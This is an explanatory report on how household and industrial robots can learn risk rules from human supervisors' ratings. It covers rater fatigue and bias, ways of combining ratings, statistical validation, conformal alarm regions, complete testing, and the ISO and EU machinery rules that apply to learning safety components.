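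In an invented example, three reference scenes get ratings of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in the first hour and 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in the second. The software could double the other ratings from the second hour to match the first. If the reference ratings changed without a pattern, no such correction would work, and the supervisor would have to rate the scenes again. Showing the scenes in different orders also helps, because errors caused by the order then vary.

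### Fatigue

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans. They correctly cleared 82.7% of the healthy cases in the early morning, but only 71.7% by late morning. Mou and colleagues also looked at people who had labelled small pictures of animals and vehicles. Nine of them passed the official attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. Passing a few attention checks is therefore weak evidence that a supervisor is still rating well.

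Performance may also improve before it declines. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person who first warms up and then gets worse along an S-shaped curve as the workload grows. Only the cases that the software hands to the person add to the workload. These curves are assumptions based on psychological research, and the tests used simulated people. If the model is right, a session should begin with a few practice scenes, and asking fewer questions should keep the supervisor's answers accurate for longer.

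Mou and colleagues built software that decides whether to answer a question itself or pass it to an expert. It tracks whether the expert's recent answers were correct and passes on fewer questions when the expert is doing badly. In tests on pictures, chest X-rays and hate speech, it did better than software that ignored time. The experts were simulated, although in the picture task their accuracy followed that of real annotators.

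The method requires knowing afterwards whether the expert was right, which nobody knows for most risk ratings. Planted scenes with known hazards would provide answers to check against. If the supervisor starts missing planted hazards that she would have caught an hour earlier, the software should stop learning from her and suggest a break.

### Ratings that respond to the robot's past behaviour

The COACH method assumes that people judge an action against the robot's usual behaviour. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption by asking people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing the green ones. In the first two rounds, it behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the trainer's group. In the third round, every dog took the same detour, which avoided the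 green squares but was longer than necessary.

People rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. Those whose dog had behaved badly gave the first step of the detour an average of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those whose dog had behaved acceptably and −10.8 from those whose dog had behaved well. The last two groups didn't differ significantly. So, on average, people rated the same step positively only when the dog had behaved badly before it.

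COACH describes such feedback with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the total reward expected after taking action a in situation s, and V is the total expected from s if the robot behaves as usual. If the robot always takes action a in s, Q equals V, so the advantage is 0. A supervisor whose risk ratings followed this pattern would stop objecting to a dangerous action once the robot always took it.

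*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with a real robot arm. Sixty people watched the arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and pushed it in the right direction when they thought it was going wrong. They believed it was learning from them, but its movements were fixed in advance. The arm was set to succeed in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the others.

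| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that people failed to correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Correct movements that people interrupted | 9.8% | 2.0% |

The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust a competent robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Even the competent robot failed in a quarter of the trials, so its mistakes were not rare, and the result does not necessarily conflict with the research on rare targets. Participants also missed more mistakes in the first half of the session than in the second, perhaps because they were still warming up.

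The rates in the table suggest that learning software should be more careful about treating silence as approval when the robot is incompetent, whereas Wang and colleagues advise more care when it is competent. In 100 trials with the competent robot, people would leave about 68 uncorrected, and fewer than one of these would be a mistake. With the incompetent robot, they would leave about 33 uncorrected, and eight or nine of those would be mistakes. So silence was wrong about 1% of the time with the competent robot and 26% with the incompetent one. A risk supervisor's silence is therefore least reliable early in training, when the robot still makes many mistakes.

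One remedy is to hide from the supervisor which version of the robot she is watching. *TraCeS* (2025) describes a method that uses one label for a whole run to learn which moments were unsafe. In its human test, a person marked whether a simulated running figure fell over, without knowing which of three learning methods controlled it. *TraCeS* produced the most runs without a fall, and the paper presents this as robustness to noisy feedback. But a fall is easy to recognise, so the labels probably contained little noise. For a household robot, an engineer could mix clips from old and new versions and check whether the same scene gets a lower rating after a series of careless runs.

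### Supervisors who misjudge what the robot can do

A supervisor may see an obstacle clearly and still misjudge whether the robot can avoid it. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) tried to estimate each supervisor's safe set from the moments when that person stepped in. The safe set is the region where the person believes the robot can still avoid a collision.

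Participants first steered a simulated vehicle for a minute to get a feel for how it turned. They then watched it drive towards obstacles and intervened when they thought it was about to crash. In total, they intervened 440 times.

To fit a person's safe set, the software compared several assumptions about how fast she believes the vehicle can turn. For each assumption, it calculated a value V for every position, which is roughly the smallest distance to the obstacle that the vehicle could keep if it steered as well as possible. Someone who thinks that it turns slowly will expect it to need more room. If an assumption matches her belief, she should step in at about the same V each time, apart from random errors. The software therefore treated the values at her interventions as draws from a normal distribution with

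μ = the average of the values
σ² = the average squared distance from μ

With these estimates, the likelihood of the data depends only on σ and the number of interventions, so the best assumption is the one whose values have the smallest spread. For example, if one assumption gives values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for three interventions and another gives 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8, the software chooses the first and estimates the person's boundary as V = 1.0.

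In the last part, participants supervised teams of simulated vehicles among ten obstacles. A vehicle had a 20% chance of failing to detect an obstacle, and the participant could then remove it. Removing an obstacle cost half as many points as a crash, so people had a reason not to remove them all. The vehicles avoided the obstacles they had detected in one of three ways:

| When the vehicle turned away | Needless interventions per trial |
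|---|---|
| At the last safe moment | 12.54 |
| At the person's own fitted boundary | 7.31 |
| As if the obstacle were twice as large | 4.68 |

An intervention was needless if the nearby vehicles had already detected the obstacle and would have avoided it. When the vehicles respected the supervisor's boundary, needless interventions fell by 42%, close to the 45% the model had predicted. Some had to remain because the boundary is an average, with about half of her interventions on each side. McPherson and colleagues note that vehicles could turn away earlier, at two standard deviations above the mean (μ + 2σ), which would cover more than 97% of the interventions used for the fit.

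The evidence for fitting a boundary to each person is weaker. Treating every obstacle as twice its size required no data about anyone and worked at least as well, since the difference between the last two rows wasn't statistically significant. Participants didn't clearly prefer their own boundary, and they didn't trust vehicles that used it significantly more than vehicles that turned at the last moment. The analysis covered only 11 people, and the researchers excluded anyone whose boundary was less cautious than the true one. Those are the people whose ratings would teach a robot to miss hazards.

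Such a boundary combines a judgement about the obstacle with a belief about the vehicle's steering. If engineers put it into a risk rule, the belief would stay there even after they improved the steering. It would be cleaner to have the robot's planner keep the distance the supervisor expects, and to base the risk value on what the robot can actually do. Whenever she interrupts a robot that was already turning away, the software could ask whether she had noticed the turn.

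### When supervisors disagree

The fitted boundaries differed between people. Three people's boundaries would have made the vehicle turn almost as late as possible, and another three would have kept it about as far away as if the obstacle were twice as large. The other five people preferred an early, gradual turn. Software that learns from several supervisors needs a way to handle such differences.

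Suppose three people rate the risk of a robot carrying solvent past a child at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The third person has noticed that the bottle is open. The risk limit is 0.1, and the rule reduces the risk to a fifth of its value when the child is farther away. All these numbers except the limit are invented.

| Method | Risk at the rated distance | Risk farther away |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.08 |
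| Median | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.18 |

At the rated distance, the choice of method makes no difference, because even the lowest rating reaches the limit. Farther away, the mean and the median allow the robot to pass with the open bottle, and only the maximum stops it. The median would be the same if the third person had entered 0.3 instead of 0.9, so it doesn't reflect how serious her warning was. The mean does depend on her rating, but low ratings from other people dilute it. If nine people enter 0.01 and one enters 0.9, the mean is 0.099 and the robot may proceed even at the rated distance. Adding more supervisors can therefore allow the robot to proceed despite a hazard that one of them has seen.

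Using the maximum keeps her warning, but it also keeps any high rating entered by mistake. If each person has a 2% chance of making that mistake, a harmless scene gets a false warning 6% of the time with three people and 18% of the time with ten. The software could use the maximum for now and ask whoever gave the highest rating what she saw. Once she answers "the bottle is open", the others can look again and change their ratings. If they still can't see that it's open, an engineer should check the recording before lowering the value.

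People may also disagree because they want different things. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) deals with comparisons in which people's choices reflect an unknown mixture of aims. One supervisor may give a slow robot a bad rating because it blocks the kitchen, while another considers only the child. Averaging their ratings would not measure risk. Asking each person to name the harm separates these cases before the software combines the ratings.

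### Why agreement with the ratings is misleading

Even if every rating is correct, rare hazards make it hard to judge how well the assessor has learned. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks contain a target. In the following invented example, 20 of 1,000 situations are dangerous:

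| Assessor | Missed hazards | False alarms | Agreement with correct ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "safe" | 20 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98.0% |
| Detects most hazards | 2 of 20 | 50 of 980 | 94.8% |

The first assessor is useless but agrees with more of the ratings. Learning software that only maximises agreement will become more like it. Engineers should therefore report missed hazards and false alarms separately, and decide beforehand how many of each they can accept.

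They can also make a missed hazard count more during training. Suppose it counts k times as much as a false alarm, and the software estimates that a situation is dangerous with probability p. A warning is worthwhile if the expected cost of staying silent, k × p, is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm, 1 − p. This is the case when

p > 1 / (k + 1)

The software warns when the probability of danger is above 50% if k = 1, or above 2% if k = 49. The higher k causes more false alarms and gives a single mistaken "dangerous" label as much influence as 49 correct "safe" ones.

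The comparison is even less reliable when the supervisor overlooks hazards. If she misses 8 of the 20 dangerous situations, a perfect assessor disagrees with her on those 8 and reaches 99.2% agreement. The assessor that always answers "safe" disagrees with her only on the 12 she noticed and reaches 98.8%. The two scores differ by only 0.4 percentage points, and the software would treat the perfect assessor's 8 extra warnings as errors to correct. An engineer should review such warnings before the software learns from them.

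### Letting a program give the feedback

A program doesn't get tired, and it applies the same standard all day. *Novel automated interactive reinforcement learning framework with a constraint-based supervisor* (Elguea-Aguinaco, Aguirre-Ortuzar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human trainer with a program called ULISES, which checks the robot's behaviour against conditions that people wrote. These conditions can concern positions, directions of movement, or the order and timing of events, and some are fuzzy.

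The task was a simplified version of removing the seal from a refrigerator door. The robot had to wait while a worker stood behind it. Once he had chosen a side, it had to pull a peg out of a slot, towards him if they were working together and away from him if they were working separately. At every step, ULISES determined which part of the task the robot was doing and where the worker was. It then gave a reward or a penalty. If the robot kept moving in the wrong direction, ULISES could also correct the movement by 15 millimetres.

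With rewards and corrections, one learning method settled after about 60,000 steps instead of 120,000, and another after 40,000 instead of 80,000. The claim that the system needs 50% less training is based on these results, but the slower runs also used ULISES, just without the corrections. The researchers did not compare ULISES with a human trainer, so the study doesn't show that it can replace one.

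The three learning methods tested succeeded in 97.3%, 86.5% and 94.8% of attempts in simulation. On a real robot, the best one succeeded in 441 of 480 attempts, or 91.9%. Some failures occurred because the camera software mistook the robot's joints for the worker's when the worker moved a lot. A person would notice this immediately, but a program using the same camera software would rate the robot based on the wrong position.

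The more basic objection is that ULISES consists of hand-written knowledge, which is what the supervisor was supposed to correct. It can teach a robot to follow known rules, but it cannot find missing ones, such as the solvent rule.

A program could still rate the hazards that have an independent measure, such as the force of a collision, and leave the rest to the supervisor. But this would remove many of the obvious dangers from the scenes she watches. The remaining hazards would be rarer, and she would be more likely to miss them, so engineers would need to plant more test scenes.

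## Checking learned rules before a robot relies on them

A learned rule can agree with every rating and still be dangerous, because it also covers situations that the supervisor never rated. Before a robot uses a changed rule base, engineers should read the changed rules, test them on situations kept out of training, search for contradictions and uncovered conditions, and then run the whole robot with its planner. Nobody appears to have tested this procedure as a whole on a robot that learns from risk ratings.

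### Reading each changed rule

For each changed rule, the engineer needs the old value, the new value and the ratings that caused the change. She should also check which objects the rule now covers. Suppose the supervisor rated only a bottle of solvent, and the software learned a risk of 0.6 for anything toxic within two squares of a person. If the object table also lists washing-up liquid as toxic, the robot will not bring it to somebody standing at the sink.

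Reading the learned rules also exposes those that fit the ratings for the wrong reason. If the supervisor rated hot drinks as less risky only in the late afternoon, the supervisor was probably tired. Ertle and colleagues required this check for severe hazards when they learned decision trees. Reading works less well when hundreds of values have changed, because several values that look reasonable separately can add up to an unreasonable total.

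### Testing on situations kept out of training

The engineers next compare the assessor's output with the correct answer in situations the software hasn't learned from. They should set aside complete runs for this test, because neighbouring moments of one run are nearly identical. Somebody other than the supervisor should decide which test situations are hazardous. Otherwise, a hazard she overlooks will also be missing from the test.

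Even if the assessor misses none of n hazardous situations, it may still miss some in the future. If its true miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of passing all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this probability is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

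p ≈ 3/n

| Hazardous tests without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% miss rate may not be good enough. A robot that meets two hazardous situations a day and misses 1% of them will miss about seven a year, which may be tolerable for scratches but not for fires.

The tests must be independent of each other and similar to what the robot will encounter. Three hundred pictures of the same bottle provide little more evidence than one, and a bound based on hot drinks doesn't apply to solvents. With one miss in 300 tests, the bound rises to about 1.6%. If the engineers then correct the rule and repeat those tests, a perfect score is weak evidence because they have used the tests for training.

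Trying many versions also weakens the evidence. A rule base with a true miss rate of 1% passes 300 new tests about 5% of the time. If engineers try 20 such versions, each on new tests, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. They should report how many versions failed before the one they want to release.

### Contradictions and uncovered conditions

Tests on sampled situations can miss a fault that occurs only at one distance or with one pair of objects. A program can look for such faults systematically. For Ertle's small robot, for example, there are 20 pairs of a carried object and another object nearby, with up to 18 squares between them. The program can calculate the risk for all 360 combinations before and after an update and list those whose risk has crossed the limit of 0.1.

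It can also search for pairs of rules that apply to the same situation and kind of harm but give values on opposite sides of the limit. For example, an engineer might write 0.6 for liquids near high voltage, and the software might learn 0.05 from a few harmless runs. A weighted average would produce a value in between and hide the conflict.

Some contradictions involve only one rule. If the risk from hot coffee is 0.3 at two squares from a person and 0.05 at one square, the robot can lower its risk value by moving closer. An engineer can specify in advance that this risk must never fall as the distance shrinks, and the program can check the rule at every distance.

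Gaps often appear when somebody splits a condition. Suppose a "near" rule covers distances up to three squares, and an engineer replaces it with one rule for distances below 1.5 squares and another for distances above 2.5. At two squares, no rule applies, and the robot may treat that position as harmless.

### Running the robot with its planner

A planner that prefers routes with low risk values will tend to pick the ones that the assessor wrongly rates as safe. Suppose ten routes lead to the kitchen, all of them dangerous, and the assessor has a 2% chance of missing the danger on each. Because the planner compares all ten, a single error is enough to make it choose a route wrongly rated as safe. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, compared with 2% for a route chosen at random. With 20 routes, it rises to about 33%, so a more thorough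 search makes the problem worse.

The engineers therefore need a separate miss rate for the routes the planner chooses. They can let the robot plan several hundred tasks in simulation, then ask someone to rate the chosen routes without seeing the assessor's values. For collisions, the simulator can measure the harm directly. They have to repeat these runs after every update, because the robot goes to different places when its rules change.

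### A region that contains most future errors

The warning system of Feldman and colleagues, which raises an alarm when a drone comes close to one of the stored states at which a person stopped earlier runs, lets engineers choose what share of future errors it may miss. The following steps determine how close the drone has to come:

1. For each of the N stored states, the software calculates the distance to the nearest other stored state.
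2. It sorts these N distances from smallest to largest.
3. If the permitted miss rate is ε, it calculates k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and uses the kth distance as the alarm radius.

With 25 stored states and a permitted miss rate of 20%, k is 26 × 0.8 = 20.8, rounded up to 21. The software then uses the 21st smallest distance as its threshold and raises an alarm whenever the robot's state is within that distance of a stored state.

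Statisticians call this approach conformal prediction. If the next error arises in the same way as the stored ones, its nearest-neighbour distance is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 21/26 (81%) chance of being among the lowest 21. This holds for any distance measure, but a poor one leads to a large region and many false alarms. To reduce false alarms, the researchers also used safe runs, and subtracted the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest unsafe one.

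Since k can't be larger than N, 25 stored errors can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/26, or 3.8%. Guaranteeing a rate of 1% requires at least 99 errors. This guarantee is weaker than the one from 300 tests, because it holds only on average over many sets of data. In ordinary conformal prediction, which uses a separate set of errors for calibration, the threshold would be the largest of 99 scores. There is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that all 99 scores lie below the true 99th percentile, in which case the actual miss rate is above 1%.

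The method also assumes that the stored errors are independent, that future errors come from the same distribution, and that the supervisor stops every unsafe run. If she doesn't recognise that solvents are dangerous, the region won't include them. The guarantee will still hold, because it covers only the errors she would have flagged.

In the first experiment, a simulated drone flew among four obstacles that its controller didn't know about and crashed in 52% of the recorded flights. With 25 recorded crashes and a permitted miss rate of 20%, the alarm stopped the drone before any collision in 50 test flights. Over 20 repetitions with new data, the share of flights that crashed without an alarm stayed within the predicted limit. The method separated safe from unsafe flights better than neural networks and support vector machines, and about as well as the best random forest, a classifier made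 of many decision trees.

In the second, one of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights of a camera-guided drone and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss a gate. The software compressed each image to 400 numbers and learned from 30 of the stopped flights and 100 safe ones. The average miss rate stayed below the permitted value with all four compression methods the researchers tried. The number of false alarms varied, and two simple methods produced fewer than a neural network trained on the same few flights.

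### When the update changes the robot's behaviour

The obvious way to use such a region is to forbid the robot to enter it. But every remaining error then lies outside the region by definition, so the region detects none of them. Feldman and colleagues compared several ways of using 25 recorded crashes, with a permitted miss rate of 10%:

| What the drone did | Flights with a crash |
|---|---|
| Ignored the recorded crashes | 52% |
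| Avoided the region almost strictly | 32% |
| Paid a penalty for entering the region | 30% |
| Used a learned failure predictor and minimised the predicted risk | 50% |
| Switched to a backup route when its plan entered the region | 14% |

When the drone avoided the region, it instead crashed at the corners of the obstacles, which the region didn't cover. The failure predictor gave low risk values even on flights that ended in a crash. The researchers suspect that the drone had moved into situations unlike those in the training data, where the predictions were wrong. Both results fit the concern that a planner minimising a risk value may end up in situations where the value is wrong.

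The backup method did best because it left the drone's behaviour unchanged, and so kept the alarm calibrated, until the planned route entered the region. The drone then steered towards a recorded safe flight that had stayed outside the region.

There is no guarantee after the switch. The researchers estimate the crash rate by multiplying the permitted miss rate by the original crash rate, here 0.1 × 0.52, or about 5%. This assumes that the backup nearly always works. The rate in the table is almost three times as high, but it comes from only 50 flights. The estimate was roughly right over 20 repetitions.

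Changes in the surroundings can also make the errors differ from the recorded ones. In that case, the region still contains at least this share of the new errors:

1 − ε − N/(N + 1) × (2d − d²)

Here d measures how much the distribution of errors has changed, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. With 25 recorded errors, a permitted miss rate of 5% and a d of only 0.1, the formula's upper bound on the miss rate is 23%.

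That is a worst case. Feldman and colleagues found that leaving a whole kind of error out of the recorded crashes was much worse than getting the proportions wrong. They varied how often the drone started on each side of the room, which changed the obstacles it hit. When the recorded crashes included both sides, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mixture they tried. When the crashes came from one side only, the miss rate rose sharply as more flights started on the other.

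For risk rules, this means the supervisor has to watch the robot again after an update that changes its routes. Situations she flagged earlier remain useful as tests that every new version must pass, but they no longer provide an estimate of the current miss rate.

### Raising values at once and lowering them after review

These checks take time, and a robot that has just come close to an accident shouldn't wait for them. The software may therefore raise risk values at once, as during supervised operation, but lower hand-written ones only after a review. The simplest version keeps both values and uses the larger:

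risk used = max(hand-written value, learned value)

If the hand-written value is 0.3 and a bored supervisor's ratings pull the learned value down to 0.05, the robot still uses 0.3.

The robot as a whole can still become less safe. Suppose a new rule keeps solvent away from people, so the planner sends the robot along the top of the stairs. If no rule covers stairs, the robot may fall and break the bottle. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, warn that excessive safety constraints can make a system less safe. They outline a safety argument for systems that learn while in use. Engineers would have to show that each change the system makes to itself introduces no new hazard, or that the system can reach a fail-safe state if one does. They did not test this argument on a system.

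A raised value therefore needs the planner runs too, even if they have to come later. Until then, the robot could keep to routes it has already travelled without a high risk rating, much as the drone fell back on recorded safe flights.

The main drawback of the policy is that the robot becomes increasingly cautious, especially in a stricter version where the software may not lower learned values either. Suppose the correct risk of a scene is 0.05, but the supervisor mistakenly enters 0.2 in 5% of cases. With a learning rate of 0.5, one mistake raises the value from 0.05 to 0.125, which is above the limit of 0.1. In the stricter version, later correct ratings can't lower it. The probability of at least one such mistake is 64% after 20 ratings and 95% after 60.

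The formula with two values is less strict because the learned value can fall again and only the hand-written one acts as a floor. But later ratings could also erase a correct warning about a rare danger. A sensible compromise is to keep raised values for severe harms until an engineer has reviewed them, and let those for minor harms fall automatically.

Engineers can measure how overcautious the learned rules have made the robot by replaying a fixed set of harmless tasks after every update, once with the original rules and once with the current ones. In an invented example with 200 tasks, the robot refuses 6 with the original rules and 22 with the current ones, so learning has added 16 refusals. The engineers then remove one learned change at a time and replay the tasks. If the robot accepts 11 of the refused tasks once a rule about liquids is removed, they should review that rule first.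 They should also record how much longer the robot takes on the tasks it still completes, since the learned rules may cause long detours.

As in the drain-cleaner example, harmless runs are a poor reason to lower a hand-written value for a rare and severe harm. The engineer needs an explanation for the lower risk, such as a new bottle that doesn't leak when it falls, and should run all four checks on the lower value.

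### Complete testing of fixed rules

Fixed rules can meet a stricter standard than a low miss rate. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (Gleirscher and Peleska, 2021) describes tests that can prove a safety controller's code matches its approved design. The paper presents the method as work in progress and illustrates it with one example, a work cell where a person and a robot share a spot welder.

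The controller tracks three risk factors, including a person being near the active welder. Each factor can be inactive, active or mitigated, so there are at most 3³ = 27 combinations. Software first selects the controller's behaviour using a mathematical model of the person, the robot and the equipment. The engineers can require, for instance, that the probability of an accident in this model stays below a set limit.

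The software uses the selected behaviour to produce the code that will run in the cell and a simpler reference table of states and transitions. It generates input sequences from the table, feeds them to the code and compares the code's responses with those in the table.

Gleirscher and Peleska call such a list of tests complete if every program that deviates from the reference fails at least one test and every equivalent program passes them all. No finite list can be complete for arbitrary programs, because a program might work correctly for a million steps and then fail. The method therefore assumes that the code has the same number of states as the reference and that the conditions for moving between them are translated correctly. Engineers can check both assumptions by analysing the code. If they hold, passing every test proves that the code is equivalent to the reference.

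The researchers also check the tests themselves. Their software creates copies of the code with deliberate faults, called mutants, and checks that the tests reject every mutant that behaves differently from the original.

The proof compares the code with the reference, so it can't reveal an error in the model both are based on. If the model leaves out solvent fumes, a controller that doesn't account for them will pass every test.

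If a robot changes its rules after each rating, engineers have no fixed reference to test it against. They can solve this by freezing a version of the rules, turning it into a table and generating new tests, which is practical because the process is automated. The tests would prove that the robot applies the approved rules correctly, but engineers would still need ratings and statistics to judge whether the rules themselves are right.

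A proof about the formula with two risk values could stay valid even as the robot learns. Engineers would let the learned value be any number between 0 and 1 and prove that the result is never below the hand-written value. They could also make mutants of the learned rules, for example by deleting the solvent rule or dividing a severity by ten, and check whether the held-out tests catch the fault. Tests that miss the fault are too weak. Nobody seems to have tried either idea with learned risk rules.

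### What the robot standards expect

*Toward Reinforcement Learning for Selection and Parameterization of Appropriate Prevention Measures* (Novak, Weistroffer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the second part of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. That part requires engineers to reduce a robot system's risks before the system goes into service. They can reduce mechanical risks by keeping people and the moving robot apart, or by limiting the force and pressure of contact. Each protective measure changes the system, so engineers have to repeat the assessment until the remaining risk is acceptable. By the same reasoning, a robot needs a new assessment when its risk rules change.

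Novak and colleagues also point out that engineers have no standard table for combining severity, exposure and probability into a risk level. Two companies can therefore reach different results for the same hazard, so a manufacturer should record which table it used to approve a learned value.

ISO 13482 is more relevant to household robots. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, describe it as the standard for service robots, including mobile servants. They look more closely at ISO/TS 15066, which was still in preparation. It assumed that experts could predict all hazards before a robot went into use, once its hardware, software and task were final. They consider this assumption incompatible with robots that learn new tasks from their users.

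One proposal is to do part of the assessment while the robot is operating. Engineers would write fixed safety requirements, and a separate program would check the robot's current behaviour against them and block violations. This is much easier than checking everything the robot might ever do, but like ULISES, the program could enforce only known rules.

### European law on safety components that learn

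The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, but the date was later corrected, according to the machine safety consultancy IBF Solutions. Six categories of machinery need an assessment by an independent body, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machinery with such systems built in.

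A learning risk assessor would probably belong to one of these two categories. Under the regulation, software can be a safety component, and a safety function is a protective function whose failure could increase a risk. But the regulation's list of definitions doesn't explain "self-evolving". A robot that adjusts its rules in the owner's kitchen seems to fit the term, but it is less clear whether a rule base that engineers trained and froze before sale does.

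The regulation doesn't apply to machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, which probably include most of the robots in the experiments on learning from ratings. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. The manufacturer of a household robot therefore has to check first whether the regulation covers the robot.

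Under the regulation, a physical or digital change made after the sale can be a "substantial modification". This means that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change, that it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that it makes further protective measures necessary. It therefore makes sense for a manufacturer to specify in advance which risk values the robot may change and by how much. An owner who installs someone else's rule base is more likely to make a substantial modification.

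Some machinery could have fallen under both the EU's machinery regulation and its AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a guide from a French occupational safety organisation, gives the example of a camera system that detects people near a machine. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, addresses this overlap by moving machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so most of that Act's requirements no longer apply to machinery directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

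The amendment didn't postpone the machinery regulation, and an official note published by the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms that it applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may therefore need an independent assessment of a learning safety component up to a year and a half before the new AI requirements apply. Until standards for the machinery regulation are available, high-risk AI systems that meet the relevant AI Act standards are presumed to meet the machinery regulation's requirements for such systems.
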